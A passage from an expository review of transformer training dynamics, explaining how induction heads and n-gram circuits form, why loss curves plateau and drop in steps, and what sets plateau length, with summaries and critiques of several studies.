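3. Among the blocks of weights that compare or copy items and labels, only multiples of the identity matrix have this property, so each block reduces to a single number. The blocks that compare positions reduce to two numbers each, because the task pairs every item's position with its label's position in a fixed way.
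4. If all weights start at zero, they have this form at the beginning and keep it throughout.

This leaves 3 numbers in the first layer, 12 in the second and 4 in the output layer. The proof assumes training on the exact average loss, but in experiments with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the weights still ended up close to the predicted form.

Only three of the 19 numbers became large, and together they make up an induction circuit. The first, α, sets how strongly each label attends to the item before it. The second, β, sets how strongly the final item attends to a label that carries a matching item. The third, γ, scales the output. When the researchers fixed the other 16 at zero, the loss curve barely changed, though the drop came slightly earlier.

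For the case in which the repeated item is the last of the N, the loss has a closed form. It can be written in terms of two attention weights:

q = e^α / (e^α + 2N − 2)

p = e^(βq) / (e^(βq) + 2N − 1)

L = (1 − γp)² + γ²(1 − p)²/(2N − 1)

Here q is the attention from the correct label to its item in the first layer, and p is the attention from the final item to the correct label in the second. The formula shows the nesting, since α affects p only through q, and p affects the loss only through γ.

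### The order and the length of the wait

Muşat and colleagues prove that the three numbers always pass ½ in the order γ, β, α. The output part comes first because a uniform average over the sequence contains a little of the correct label, so copying it improves the prediction slightly. Once γ has grown, attending to the right place in the second layer also helps. The signal for this is faint, because each label carries only about 1/(2N) of its item while the first layer's attention is uniform. The first layer learns last, once the other two parts can use a clearer trace of the item.

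The time until γ passes ½ grows in proportion to N, and the times for β and α grow in proportion to N², so doubling the number of pairs roughly quadruples the time the circuit takes to form. The proof assumes gradient flow, starting values of zero, orthogonal inputs and a model that trains only these three numbers. The experiments that confirm the N² growth use the same restricted model, so they test the derivation more than whether it applies to ordinary transformers. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) also found a link with context length in language-model pretraining, where batch size and context size together predicted when induction heads formed.

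The equations give more detail about the wait than the theorem does. For large N, and once γ is close to 1, the early phase follows

dβ/dt = e^α/(2N²) and dα/dt = βe^α/(2N²)

These equations have the same form as those for value weights and attention in the toy model of Zucchet and colleagues, with β corresponding to the value weights. As in that model, α = β²/2 and the growth runs away after a fixed time, which here is about 2.5N² units, or roughly 600 units with 16 pairs.

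By the definition of Muşat and colleagues, an induction head has emerged once the last of the three numbers passes ½, but the loss does not drop then. With 16 pairs, α reaches ½ roughly 70% of the way to the drop. At that point the loss is only 0.003 below its plateau of 0.97, and the attention maps have barely changed. The correct label's attention to its item has risen from 3% at the start to 5%, and the final item's attention to the correct label has risen from 3.1% to 3.3%.

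Setting the first layer's attention to be perfect from the start (q = 1) in the same equations simulates one of the clamping experiments, and it shrinks the wait from about 600 units to about 30. The matching experiment is Singh and colleagues' clamp on the whole first layer, which made the drop much sharper. Giving their model only a perfect previous-token pattern made little difference, because it still had to learn to copy the attended token forward, which the simplified model does automatically.

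Copying to the output is also simpler here. A single number, γ, controls it for every label, so adding labels can't make it harder. The transformer of Singh and colleagues had to learn each label's representation and how to turn it into an answer. Although γ is learned early here, copying may be the slow part in other models.

### What a drop dates

All of these models can produce a sudden drop in loss even though none of their parts changes suddenly. In the three-number model, when the product reaches 10% of its target, each number is already at 46% of its own target. When the product reaches 50%, each number is at 79%. The loss drops when the product becomes large enough to affect predictions, but the parts have been growing since the start of training.

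Attention maps can hide this gradual growth. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), a two-layer transformer learned to find a match in its input and copy what followed. Its previous-token heads and induction heads both became recognisable around step 200, as the loss dropped. Reddy's measurements show similar timing. Both results are consistent with the order that Muşat and colleagues derived. Softmax keeps attention nearly uniform until the scores are fairly large, so two heads whose scores began to grow at different times may still sharpen almost together.

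The loss curve is therefore a reasonable guide to when the whole circuit starts to work, at least in models that have no other way to solve the task. It is a poor guide to when a given part began to form. The date for a part also depends on what the researcher measures, since a threshold on α gives a much earlier date than a threshold on attention or on the loss.

When a model has redundant heads, the circuit that causes the drop may use different heads from the circuit in the finished model. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports that in the language model OLMoE, the two heads with the strongest induction behaviour at formation fell from 165 and 156 times the level expected from uniform attention to 3 times and 1 times that level by the end of training. Tracing the finished model's induction heads back through the checkpoints would have missed both.

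## Tasks that are learned in several steps

Half of an induction circuit barely reduces the loss on its own, so the loss curve has one main drop. Other tasks can be partly solved with simpler rules, and a transformer may learn several of these in turn before it learns the best one, so the loss falls in steps. Markov chains are a convenient test case because a short calculation gives the height of each step.

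### The height of each step

A *Markov chain* is a random sequence in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. For example, a two-state chain might stay in state 0 with probability 0.9 and in state 1 with probability 0.6. In the long run, it moves from 0 to 1 as often as it moves back, so 0.1 times the share of 0s equals 0.4 times the share of 1s. The chain therefore spends 80% of its time in state 0.

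| Rule for predicting the next token | Calculation | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | ln 2 | 0.693 |
| Overall frequencies | −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 | 0.500 |
| Probabilities given the token just before | 0.8 × 0.325 + 0.2 × 0.673 | 0.395 |

In the last row, 0.325 is the average loss after a 0 (−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1) and 0.673 is the average loss after a 1. No rule can bring the overall average loss below 0.395, because older tokens add no information. Researchers call the second rule a *unigram* solution, because it uses single tokens, and the third a *bigram* solution, because it uses pairs of neighbours.

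The heights of the plateaus depend on the chain's transition probabilities. If both states had a 0.9 chance of staying, each would make up half of the sequence, and the unigram rule would give a loss of 0.693, the same as guessing. The middle plateau would then disappear, and the loss could fall straight to 0.325.

A plateau at 0.500 suggests that the model is using the unigram rule but doesn't prove it, since other rules could have the same loss. So researchers also compare the model's predictions with those of each rule, using the *KL divergence*. This is the average of ln(p/q) over outcomes drawn from p, where p and q are the two sets of probabilities, and it is zero only if they agree. In the example, the divergence between the true probabilities and the unigram rule averages 0.106, which is the height of the second step.

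### Chains that the model has to infer

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) drew a new Markov chain with random transition probabilities for each training sequence. The transformer had to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself, which is a form of *in-context learning*. If every sequence had come from the same chain, the transformer could have stored the probabilities in its weights and would have needed no attention.

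Suppose the input so far is 0 1 0 1 0 0 1 0. Three of the eight tokens are 1s, so the unigram rule gives 1 a probability of 3/8. But the current token is 0, and the tokens after the earlier 0s are 1, 1, 0 and 1. Counting only these gives 1 a probability of 3/4. The best estimate adds one to each count to allow for the small sample, which gives (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 2/3.

The step heights are now averages over chains. For two states and very long sequences, they are 0.69 for guessing, 0.56 for the unigram rule and 0.48 for the bigram rule. With short sequences, the last two are somewhat higher because the estimates are less precise.

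Edelman and colleagues trained transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs on sequences of 100 tokens, mostly with two or three states. The models first gave all states equal probability and soon moved to the unigram rule. The loss then fell only slightly for a long time before dropping rapidly to near the bigram level. During the plateau, the models' predictions were much closer to the unigram rule than to the bigram rule. During the rapid drop, they moved away from the unigram rule and toward the bigram rule. Training runs with ten different seeds went through the same stages, though the drops came at different times.

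By the end of training, the two layers had formed an induction circuit in which the second layer attended to every token that had followed an earlier copy of the current token. In the example above, the second layer would attend to 1, 1, 0 and 1 and average them. Edelman and colleagues call this a *statistical induction head* because it computes a probability from all the matches. A transformer with only one layer never improved on the unigram solution, even with eight times as much training.

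To find out which layer learns first, the researchers analysed a minimal model with two sets of weights. One controls how far back the first layer attends, and the other controls which tokens count as a match in the second layer. The weights within each set start equal. For long sequences of two states, the first gradient step raises the second layer's weights for matching tokens about four times as much as those for other tokens. In the same step, the first layer's largest weight becomes the one for the current position, which is useless for matching. The weight for one position back becomes the largest only after the second step. Muşat and colleagues proved a similar order for their three-number model, in which the first layer also learned last.

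The evidence from the transformer is less clear because its second-layer attention depends on the first layer's output. The second layer's weights could be nearly right while its attention map still looks wrong.

In the minimal model, training also teaches the first layer to look back three or five tokens, although only looking back one token helps. If both states have the same probability a of staying, and λ = 2a − 1, then tokens d steps apart have a correlation of λ^d. How strongly training pushes the layer to look back d steps depends on the average of λ^(d+1) over all chains. This power is positive for every chain when d is odd, but when d is even, chains that tend to stay and chains that tend to switch cancel out in the average. For uniformly random a, the average is 1/3 for d = 1, 0 for d = 2 and 1/5 for d = 3.

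Edelman and colleagues found the same alternating pattern in the transformer's first layer shortly before the second drop. This suggests the first layer was already changing in the predicted way when the loss had hardly moved.

Learning takes more steps when the next token depends on the two tokens before it. On this task, transformers with three heads per layer went through four stages, predicting first with equal probabilities, then with unigrams, bigrams and finally *trigrams* (groups of three tokens). Models with one head per layer got no further than bigrams.

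### Whether the unigram solution causes a delay

Learning the unigram solution first might help or delay learning the bigram solution. Edelman and colleagues tested this by training models on two-state chains from a range of distributions and evaluating every model on the original distribution. At one end of the range, the next token hardly depended on the current one, so the unigram rule was close to optimal. At the other end, the chain had similar probabilities of staying in each state, so the states' frequencies gave almost no information. Models trained on chains where the frequencies were uninformative learned the bigram solution much faster and had no long plateau.

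This supports the idea that the unigram solution is a distraction, but the change in the data also made pairs more useful for prediction. When both states have the same probability of staying, drawn uniformly at random, the bigram rule beats the unigram rule by 0.19 nats, compared with 0.08 in the original task. That larger advantage could speed up learning even if the unigram solution did not interfere.

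Calculations for the minimal model provide some independent support. When both states have the same probability of staying, the first layer no longer strongly favours the current position at the start, so the model no longer moves towards the unigram solution. But even on the original data, the minimal model hardly pauses at that solution, so it cannot be used to estimate how long the transformer is delayed there. Edelman and colleagues claim only that the unigram solution may delay the next one.

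### Why the gradient is small at each step

An *n-gram* model predicts each token from the n − 1 tokens before it. In *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) asked why training slows down at solutions that use fewer of these tokens. They trained a transformer on sequences in which each token depends on the three before it, and the loss plateaus matched the losses of n-gram models that use fewer than three.

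One study uses a two-layer transformer in which each first-layer head can fetch the token a certain distance back. The second layer compares these tokens with earlier parts of the sequence and averages the tokens that follow each match. Switching off the heads for distances greater than k − 1, and the second-layer weights that read from them, turns this model into a shorter k-gram solution.

The gradient nearly vanishes at this point for the following reasons:

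1. The gradient for a weight is an average over sequences. Each term multiplies the error in the prediction by the effect of that weight on the prediction.
2. At a k-gram solution, the effect of every weight depends only on the probabilities that generated the sequence and the last k − 1 tokens.
3. For any given values of these, the prediction is correct on average over the older tokens, so the errors cancel.

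Suppose a bigram solution gives A a probability of 0.5 after B. The true probability is 0.8 if C came before B and 0.2 if D did, and the two cases are equally common. A small change to any single weight changes the prediction in the same way in both cases, so the improvement in one is cancelled by the harm in the other. To tell the cases apart, one head has to copy the token two places back and the second layer has to use it. The weights for both steps are zero, so changing only one of them doesn't reduce the loss. The same is true of the two-weight model at its saddle point.

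Varre and colleagues call these solutions *near-stationary* because the gradient is exactly zero only in a limit. They show that its size is

√c · O(E‖p − p̂ₖ‖²) + O(T√c · e^(−c))

Here T is the sequence length and c is the scale of the attention weights. The vector p holds the true probabilities given the last k − 1 tokens, p̂ₖ is the model's estimate of them, and E is the average over sequences. The first term arises because counts from a finite sequence are imprecise, and the second because softmax with finite weights always puts a little attention on the wrong positions. Both terms vanish only when T and c grow without limit.

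Varre and colleagues state that the first term shrinks exponentially with T, but the squared error of a frequency estimated from T observations normally shrinks only as 1/T. Their conclusion still holds at this slower rate if c grows in proportion to T, but the gradient at realistic lengths may be larger than it would be under exponential decay.

The theorem concerns particular points and doesn't establish whether training reaches them or how long it stays near them. It also doesn't explain the order of the steps, since under certain assumptions the argument extends to a rule that matches only the token two places back.

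In an experiment with five symbols, sequences of 32 tokens and a trigram task, the two first-layer heads both began with uniform attention. At the next plateau, both attended to the previous token, although one head would have been enough. The second head then shifted its attention to the token two places back, and the loss dropped to the trigram level.

### Heads that compete before they specialise

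*Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* looks more closely at how heads divide a task. In its main task, the next token depends on the previous 12 tokens, in three groups of four. The average of each group is multiplied by that group's fixed matrix, and the sum of the three results determines the probabilities for the next token. The matrices differ in strength, and the nearest group has the strongest one. The rule is the same for every sequence, so the model can store it in its weights, and one layer with three heads is enough for the task.

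*Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* reports the following attention maps:

| Training step | Attention of the three heads |
|---|---|
| 0 | Uniform |
| 60 | All three on the strongest group, with a little on the second |
| 300 | Two on the strongest group, one on the second |
| 1,000 | One on each group |

The researchers also trained models with access to only the last 4 or 8 tokens. The full model's predictions first approached those of the 4-token model and then those of the 8-token model. At each stage, the full model had therefore learned both where to attend and how to use the information there.

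All the heads learn to attend to the same group first because they start out almost alike. With uniform attention, each head's value matrix learns a mixture of all three matrices, dominated by the strongest. Shifting attention towards the strongest group then brings the largest gain for every head.

For a simplified version with squared error, the researchers proved that identical heads all end up on the strongest position, each supplying an equal share of its contribution. Because the heads receive the same gradients, none can move to a different position, which explains why the model with exactly identical heads never learned more than one pattern. If the heads differ slightly at the start, by ε, they stay close together for at least a time proportional to ln(1/ε).

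When one of three heads leaves the first group for the second, the other two must raise their shares from a third to a half. The departing head's value weights begin to change before its attention moves, so it applies the second group's matrix to tokens from the first group. The remaining heads learn an opposite term that cancels this error, and the term fades as the departing head's attention shifts. The same cancelling term appears in a small transformer trained on the original task. The proof that the departing head learns the second group assumes that it has already moved slightly in that direction.

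The step heights are also known in the simplified version. The loss above the noise floor is half the sum of the squared strengths of the groups not yet learned. With strengths of 2.25, 1.5 and 1, this loss starts at 4.16 and falls to 1.63, then 0.50, then 0 as the groups are learned.

The steps depend on how much the groups differ in strength. When each group was 1.5 times as strong as the next, the transformer's loss had three clear stages. At 1.3 times, the stages began to merge. With equal strengths there were only two stages, because the model learned one group first, by chance, and then the other two together. A single drop can therefore mark the appearance of two attention patterns.

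With less training data, the model completed fewer stages before its validation loss stopped improving. With 600 samples, it attended mainly to the two strongest groups and little to the third, even after its value matrices had begun to fit noise. Stopping training at the best validation loss therefore gave a model that used only the most important positions.

### Memorising chains or inferring them

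A model can also predict a Markov chain by recognising it as one from training. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (April 2026) examines when this happens. The researchers drew K chains with ten states each before training and generated all training sequences from them. The transformer had two layers, each with attention and an MLP. It could *infer* the transition probabilities from the sequence, as in the work of Edelman and colleagues, or *memorise* all K chains and identify which one had generated the sequence.

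Inference works on any chain, while recognition works only on the K known chains. Recognition needs less of the sequence, though, because picking one of K chains is easier than estimating 90 probabilities. Either approach can use single-token or pair frequencies, which makes four possible solutions. Every model started with inference from single-token frequencies (unigram inference), and what it learned next depended on K.

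| Number of chains | What the model does next | Where the training loss settles |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Recognises the chain from frequencies, then gradually from pairs | Briefly near the loss for recognition from frequencies, then at the loss for recognition from pairs |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Switches abruptly to bigram inference, later drifts to recognition | Near the bigram loss at first, then lower |
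| Above about 7,000 | Switches abruptly to bigram inference and keeps it | At the bigram loss |

The lower threshold depends on whether the model learns bigram inference before it memorises the chains. Above the threshold, bigram inference appears after the same number of steps for any K, whereas memorising takes longer as K grows. The researchers tested this explanation by changing how quickly the model learned each solution. Slowing the learning of previous-token attention, without changing the architecture, roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the second MLP the identity of the current chain made memorising easier and raised the threshold tenfold.

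Near the threshold, the outcome depends on chance. With 94 chains and 64 seeds, some models formed an induction head early, while others had not formed one after 50,000 steps. Few models ended up in between, probably because the solution that first predicts better also receives most of the gradient.

The upper threshold seems to depend on capacity. Between the two thresholds, a model may generalise well to new chains for a while and then lose this ability as it memorises. The delay before memorisation becomes dominant grows rapidly with K, and the estimate of 7,000 comes from extrapolating this trend. A second method, based on the share of chains that the model memorises, gives about 5,000. No run can show directly that a model would never memorise with more training.

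### New circuits and reused parts

The steps differ in how much of the earlier solution they keep. In the three-group task, the heads that don't switch keep their attention pattern and change only their values. In the trigram task, one head keeps attending to the previous token while another shifts to an earlier one. These steps extend a working circuit by repurposing a redundant head.

The change from unigrams to bigrams is more thorough. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* traces each solution by cutting the connections between components one at a time. In the unigram solution, the first attention layer averages the sequence and the first MLP turns that average into a prediction. In the bigram solution, a statistical induction head takes over, so little of the first layer's old attention pattern remains and the second layer takes on a new role.

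To recognise a memorised chain, the model reuses parts of other circuits. When it recognises the chain from frequencies, it keeps the first layer's average and also uses the current token and the second MLP. When it recognises the chain from pairs, it uses the same previous-token attention as the induction circuit, but the second layer averages all the pairs instead of selecting matches. The researchers took this average from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it while the model was processing a sequence from another. The model then predicted with the first chain's probabilities, which shows that the later layers use this average to determine which chain to apply.

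An old solution can also help start a new one without becoming part of it. The researchers reduced the transformer to a model with two attention layers, eight trainable numbers and a set of position weights. On its unigram plateau, three paths through the model compute the same average. Only one of them remains in the bigram solution, but one of the other two is the main reason previous-token attention starts to form. This happens because a random chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the state it was in just before the current one, so attending to the previous token improves the average a little.

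To test this, the researchers replaced the second-to-last token with a random draw, which removed the correlation. Previous-token attention then grew with the square of training time instead of linearly, because it now depended on the second layer improving first. This result is consistent with the evidence that the unigram solution causes a delay, because one path in the unigram solution can push the next circuit in the right direction while the solution as a whole leaves less error for that circuit to correct.

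In this reduced model, the initial gradients shrink roughly as 1/N, up to a logarithmic factor, where N is the sequence length. The plateau is therefore nearly flat but slopes slightly towards the induction circuit, which fits the description of these solutions as *near*-stationary.

The height of a step can identify the rule a model follows without identifying the circuit that implements it. The researchers also forced the second layer's attention to stay uniform, which prevented induction heads from forming. With a wide enough residual stream, the transformer still went through all four kinds of solution, including bigram inference. It averaged information about neighbouring pairs over the whole sequence, and the second MLP computed the transition probabilities from that average.

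## What sets the length of a plateau

The height of a plateau is often easy to calculate from the task, but its length is harder to predict because it depends on the data, the architecture, the optimiser and chance. Researchers usually measure the length as an *emergence time*, the number of training steps until the loss or accuracy passes a chosen threshold.

### Sequence length and dimension

In the toy model of Zucchet and colleagues, the wait grows almost in proportion to the sequence length T and to the square root of the input dimension d. They also trained an ordinary transformer with two layers and four heads per layer, using Adam. The task again had one relevant token, but its position changed at random between sequences, and an extra entry in its vector marked it as relevant. The number of steps until the loss had fallen by 80% closely followed

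steps = 0.76 · d^1.29 · T^0.80 · B^(−0.80)

where B is the number of times the relevant token appears in the sequence. For T = 256, d = 64 and B = 1, this gives about 14,000 steps.

The exponents differ from those of the toy model and also vary with the details of the set-up. The table shows how much longer the plateau becomes, according to each fit, when one quantity doubles.

| Model and task | Doubling the length | Doubling the dimension |
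|---|---|---|
| Toy model | 1.99 times | 1.40 times |
| Two-layer transformer, Adam | 1.74 times | 2.45 times |
| One layer and one head, Adam | 1.48 times | 2.48 times |
| One layer and one head, plain gradient descent | 2.10 times | 2.71 times |
| Transformer with the relevant token in a fixed position | 1.22 times | 2.33 times |

Sequence length affects the plateau much less when the relevant token's position is fixed. The fit was then almost the same whether or not the input also marked the token, so the model apparently used position rather than the marker. Two tasks with the same sequence length and number of relevant tokens can therefore have plateaus of very different lengths, depending on how the input indicates where to attend.

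### Looking up one pair among many

An induction circuit needs two attention patterns, and Zucchet and colleagues studied how this affects the length of the plateau in *associative recall*. Each sequence in this task lists pairs of tokens, a key followed by its value, and ends with one of the keys. After M P, D K, R T and then D, the correct answer is K. The pairings change with every sequence, so the model has to look up the answer in the sequence itself.

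For N pairs and a vocabulary of V tokens, the number of steps until accuracy reached 5% followed

steps = 0.55 · V^0.79 · N^2.25

Doubling the vocabulary lengthens the plateau by a factor of 1.7, but doubling the number of pairs lengthens it by a factor of 2^2.25, or about 4.8. With a vocabulary of 256 tokens, the formula gives about 22,000 steps for 16 pairs and 107,000 for 32.

In a four-layer transformer, the third layer learned to attend from each value to its key, and the fourth learned to attend from the final token to the correct value. Both attention patterns appeared during a single drop in loss, as accuracy jumped.

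Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the exponent for pairs is so high because each of the two patterns contributes to it. Muşat and colleagues derived a similar exponent, 2, for their simplified induction circuit. But a single pattern contributed only 0.80 in the two-layer transformer, so two would give 1.6 if their exponents added.

Part of the gap could come from how the researchers measured the wait. They used smaller learning rates for larger tasks, which usually means more steps. The 5% threshold may also mark different events in short and long sequences. A model that picks one of the values in the sequence at random is right 6.3% of the time with 16 pairs, but only 3.1% with 32. Reddy's model went through a similar guessing stage. If this one did too, it would cross the threshold when it started guessing with 16 pairs, but only when the circuit formed with 32.

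### Repetition within and between sequences

Repeating the relevant token B times within a sequence gives it a larger share of the initial, nearly uniform attention. The toy model's plateau shortens in proportion to 1/B. In the two-layer transformer, doubling B shortens the plateau by 43%. In associative recall, repetition sped up emergence by up to a factor of 4.

Repetition can also occur between sequences. Zucchet and colleagues chose one vector in the toy task and used it as the relevant token in a fraction p of all sequences. The wait is then proportional to

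√d · T / √(p²d + (1 − p)²)

With d = 256 and p = 0.1, the plateau is about 1.8 times shorter than without repetition. The value weights quickly learn to process the frequent vector, which gives attention a useful gradient. Better attention then speeds up learning for all the other vectors. In associative recall, the researchers queried two of the tokens more often than the rest, and emergence was up to twice as fast.

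Both gains were measured on test sequences without repetition. More repetition always made the training loss fall sooner, but heavy repetition produced models that did poorly on the test sequences for a long time. If the queried key appears twice and every other key once, the model can answer correctly by choosing the most frequent value, but this rule fails when every key appears once. Test accuracy sometimes began to rise late in training, probably because a few training sequences still contained no repetition. In the toy model, a frequent vector also slows learning in the long run, since the model rarely sees the others.

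### Training on the same examples again

Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, repeated whole training examples. In one task, a transformer with 35 million weights had to multiply two numbers of up to a million and give the result modulo 67. Accuracy rose in sudden steps separated by plateaus, the last two at 51% and 99%. Every run processed 600 million examples in total, but the number of distinct examples varied.

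| Distinct examples | Runs with at least 50% accuracy | Runs with 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 5 or 10 million | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| 25 million | 13 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| 50 million | 22 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| 100 million | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| New examples throughout | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The runs with the fewest distinct examples overfitted, and those with 100 million were apparently still on a plateau. When Charton and Kempe extended training to 2 billion examples, counting repeats, 5 of 19 runs with 100 million distinct examples reached 99% accuracy. No run trained only on new examples did.

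Mixing repeated and new examples worked better than using either alone. The researchers drew a quarter of the training examples from a fixed random set of 2.5 million and generated the rest afresh. The model saw each example in the fixed set about 60 times, and 58% of 26 runs reached 99% accuracy. In a second task, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a similar mixture raised the number of divisors below 100 that the model got right from 25 to 67. Choosing especially informative examples for the fixed set helped little or not at all. The mixture failed when repeated and new examples came in separate batches.

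The explanation for frequent vectors probably does not apply here. A random set of 2.5 million examples has almost the same statistics as new data, so repeating it does not make any particular kind of input much more common. The model must benefit from seeing the exact same example again, but Charton and Kempe do not explain how.

### Training on several tasks at once

More variety can also shorten a plateau, if it comes from other tasks. In *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to infer an unknown function from example inputs and outputs, then predict its output for the next input. The tasks included linear regression, where the function was a weighted sum of ten numbers, and sparse parity, where it was the product of two of ten signs.

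The researchers trained on every combination of six such tasks and averaged the number of steps each task took to leave its plateau:

| Tasks trained together | Linear regression | Quadratic regression | Sparse parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35,600 | 17,100 | More than 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 13,800 | 9,900 | 26,500 |
| 3 | 4,800 | 5,100 | 6,600 |
| 6 | 1,900 | 2,400 | 2,300 |

The batch size stayed the same, so with six tasks only a sixth of each batch was linear regression. The model therefore left the plateau after about 1/110 as many linear-regression sequences as when it trained on that task alone. Even the fastest task sped up, from 9,700 steps alone to 1,900 in the mixture, so an easy task shortening the plateau for the others cannot fully explain the effect.

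Kim and colleagues propose that the tasks share a component that is slow to learn. During the plateau, their models distinguished sequences from different tasks but did not use the examples that identified the particular function. Kim and colleagues then trained a model on one task until it was just leaving the plateau and switched it to another. The second task's plateau was shorter than usual, as their proposal predicts.

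Training a model first on a lookup task that requires an induction head did not shorten the other plateaus much, even though an induction head seems a natural candidate for the shared component. One task, based on sequences from random automata, shortened the plateaus of the others, but its own did not get shorter.

### Sparse patterns and long contexts

Baherwani and colleagues used a parity task, which they call a *linear map*, to vary the correct attention pattern directly. They changed the number of input bits, S, and the number of those bits that each output depends on, s. With S = 8, the model learned the task for every s. With S = 16, it had the most trouble when each output depended on about half of the bits. With S = 32, it almost never learned the task within 10,000 steps unless each output depended on one bit or on all of them.

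Part of the difficulty comes from the number of possible input subsets. There are 560 ways to choose 3 of 16 inputs and 12,870 ways to choose 8, but only one way to choose all 16. However, the model learned the task with 3 of 16 inputs and generally failed at the one with 2 of 32, which has only 496 possible subsets. Longer sequences must make learning harder in some other way, such as by giving each relevant token less of the initial attention.

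A second task kept the pattern simple and varied the context. It used a *cellular automaton*, a row of cells that all change colour according to the same rule. Here, each cell's next colour depended on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Each sequence contained 16 successive states of a row under one of 256 rules, and a four-layer transformer had to predict the cells one by one.

With short rows, the loss fell smoothly. As the researchers lengthened the rows from 4 to 256 cells, a plateau appeared and grew longer, and with 512 cells the model made no progress in 10,000 steps. Changing the number of rules or colours mostly had no effect on the plateau, except where the task became too hard to learn.

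The number of states per sequence had a less regular effect. Adding states to very short sequences shortened the plateau, but adding more lengthened it. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that very short sequences contain too little information to identify the rule. This may matter early in training, before the model knows any of the rules, but a model that had memorised all 256 rules would need only a small number of cells to tell them apart.

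In both tasks, the plateau is almost entirely the time the model needs to find where to attend. The researchers supplied the attention pattern by adding a fixed bonus to the attention scores of the correct positions. With cellular automata, this shortened the plateau to about 100 steps, whatever the length of the row. With the linear map, a model that had to find 8 of 16 inputs made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without the bonus, but finished learning in fewer than 1,000 with it.

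### Heads, layers and a different architecture

More attention heads lowered the final loss in both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches separately for the right pattern, so a model with more heads is more likely to find it. A model with 128 heads, each working with a single number per token, could still learn the linear map, but it learned cellular automata slowly, probably because such small heads can't carry enough information about the rule.

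In the single-token task of Zucchet and colleagues, by contrast, doubling the number of heads lengthened the plateau by about 12%. They did not adjust the learning rate for each size, which may explain the longer plateau. The number of patterns to learn may also matter, since a linear map has 16 separate rows that different heads can learn, while the single-token task has one relevant position per sequence. But it cannot be the only factor, because Singh and colleagues found that extra heads made the drop come earlier even though one head was enough to solve their task.

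Extra layers helped with cellular automata when there were many rules, but they hurt with the linear map. Models with 8 or 12 layers failed to learn the map, which one-layer models learned reliably.

The MLP-Mixer, which has no attention, did best on the linear map. It combines positions using learned weights that stay the same for every input. It learned linear maps that the transformer could not, including some with 32 inputs. This makes sense because the correct positions never change in this task, so the model doesn't need to compute them from queries and keys. The MLP-Mixer did worse than the transformer on cellular automata, probably because it has to learn the same three-cell window separately for each position.

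### Differences between seeds

Since the random seed affects the order in which a model learns the rows of a linear map, a single run that learns row 5 before row 12 is no evidence that row 5 is easier. Likewise, if the plateau lengths in two settings differ by a factor of 1.5 with one run each, the difference could be due to chance, and only repeated runs can show how likely that is.

Chance matters even more when many runs never reach the drop. In the multiplication experiment, 7 of 25 runs with 50 million distinct examples reached 99% accuracy. A researcher who trained only one such model would have a 72% chance of concluding that it cannot learn the task. If the researcher trained five, all five would still fail about 19% of the time.

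This affects one of Charton and Kempe's claims. In a third task, a small transformer had to compute the eigenvalues of 10 × 10 matrices. With a mixture of repeated and new examples, 9 of 105 runs exceeded 60% accuracy. With only new examples, none of 5 did. This comparison is weak evidence that repetition helped, because if the true success rate were 9 in 105 in both cases, all five runs would still fail 64% of the time. The multiplication result is much stronger evidence. If the true success rate were 28%, the chance of 30 failures in a row would be about 1 in 20,000.

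Averaging loss curves over seeds can also mislead. If three runs each drop once, at steps 2,000, 5,000 and 8,000, their average has three smaller drops instead of one large one. With many seeds, the average can look like a smooth decline. Plotting the runs separately, along with the share of runs that learned the task, avoids this problem.

### Optimiser and starting weights

Zucchet and colleagues trained the same one-layer transformer with Adam and with plain stochastic gradient descent, choosing each learning rate by hand. With T = 64 and d = 64, their fits give a plateau of about 3,600 steps for Adam and 219,000 for gradient descent. The ratio of about 60 depends on the two learning rates, but each rate stayed fixed as the task grew, so the exponents are more informative. Doubling the sequence length multiplies the plateau length by 1.48 with Adam and 2.10 with gradient descent.

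The second figure is close to the toy model's 1.99, which suggests that Adam is the main reason length matters less in the full transformer. Adam does not explain the effect of dimension, which is much stronger in the transformer than in the toy model with either optimiser.

None of these fits includes the size of the starting weights. In the model with three weights that multiply each other, making the starting values ten times smaller makes the plateau about ten times longer, compared with less than twice as long when there are only two weights. A fit made at one starting scale may therefore be far off at another, especially for a circuit with several interdependent parts.

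### Predicting the length of a new plateau

Aoyama and colleagues came closest to a general formula, for induction heads in language models. They dated the emergence of these heads by the first bend in a curve that tracks how strongly the best head attends to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current one. For a batch of b sequences with c tokens each, the fit is

steps = 574,000 / (b^0.37 · c^0.62)

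With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 steps. Model size made no significant difference, and repeating six of the configurations with two more seeds gave similar times.

In this formula, doubling the context shortens the wait by 35% when counted in steps, but lengthens it by 30% when counted in tokens. In associative recall, doubling the context lengthens the wait almost fivefold. The model there answers only one question per sequence, so more pairs only add distractions. A language model predicts every token, so a longer text gives it more to learn from at each step.

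Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between the predicted and observed numbers of tokens. This overstates the formula's precision, because the number of tokens is the number of steps multiplied by the batch size and context length, which are both known in advance. They also refitted the formula for each seed instead of testing the original constants on the new runs. They expect a different vocabulary size to shift the emergence time, so even the constant may not hold for another language model.

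No fit described here predicts the emergence time on a task that was not used to make it. When the sequence is four times as long, the toy model predicts an emergence time about 4 times as long, the fit to the two-layer transformer predicts 3 times, the fit to associative recall predicts 23 times, and the language-model formula predicts less than half the original time. The toy model correctly predicts that repetition shortens the plateau and that longer sequences lengthen it in the synthetic tasks, but the size of each effect has to be measured on the task in question.

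## Grokking, where a circuit forms before the test loss falls

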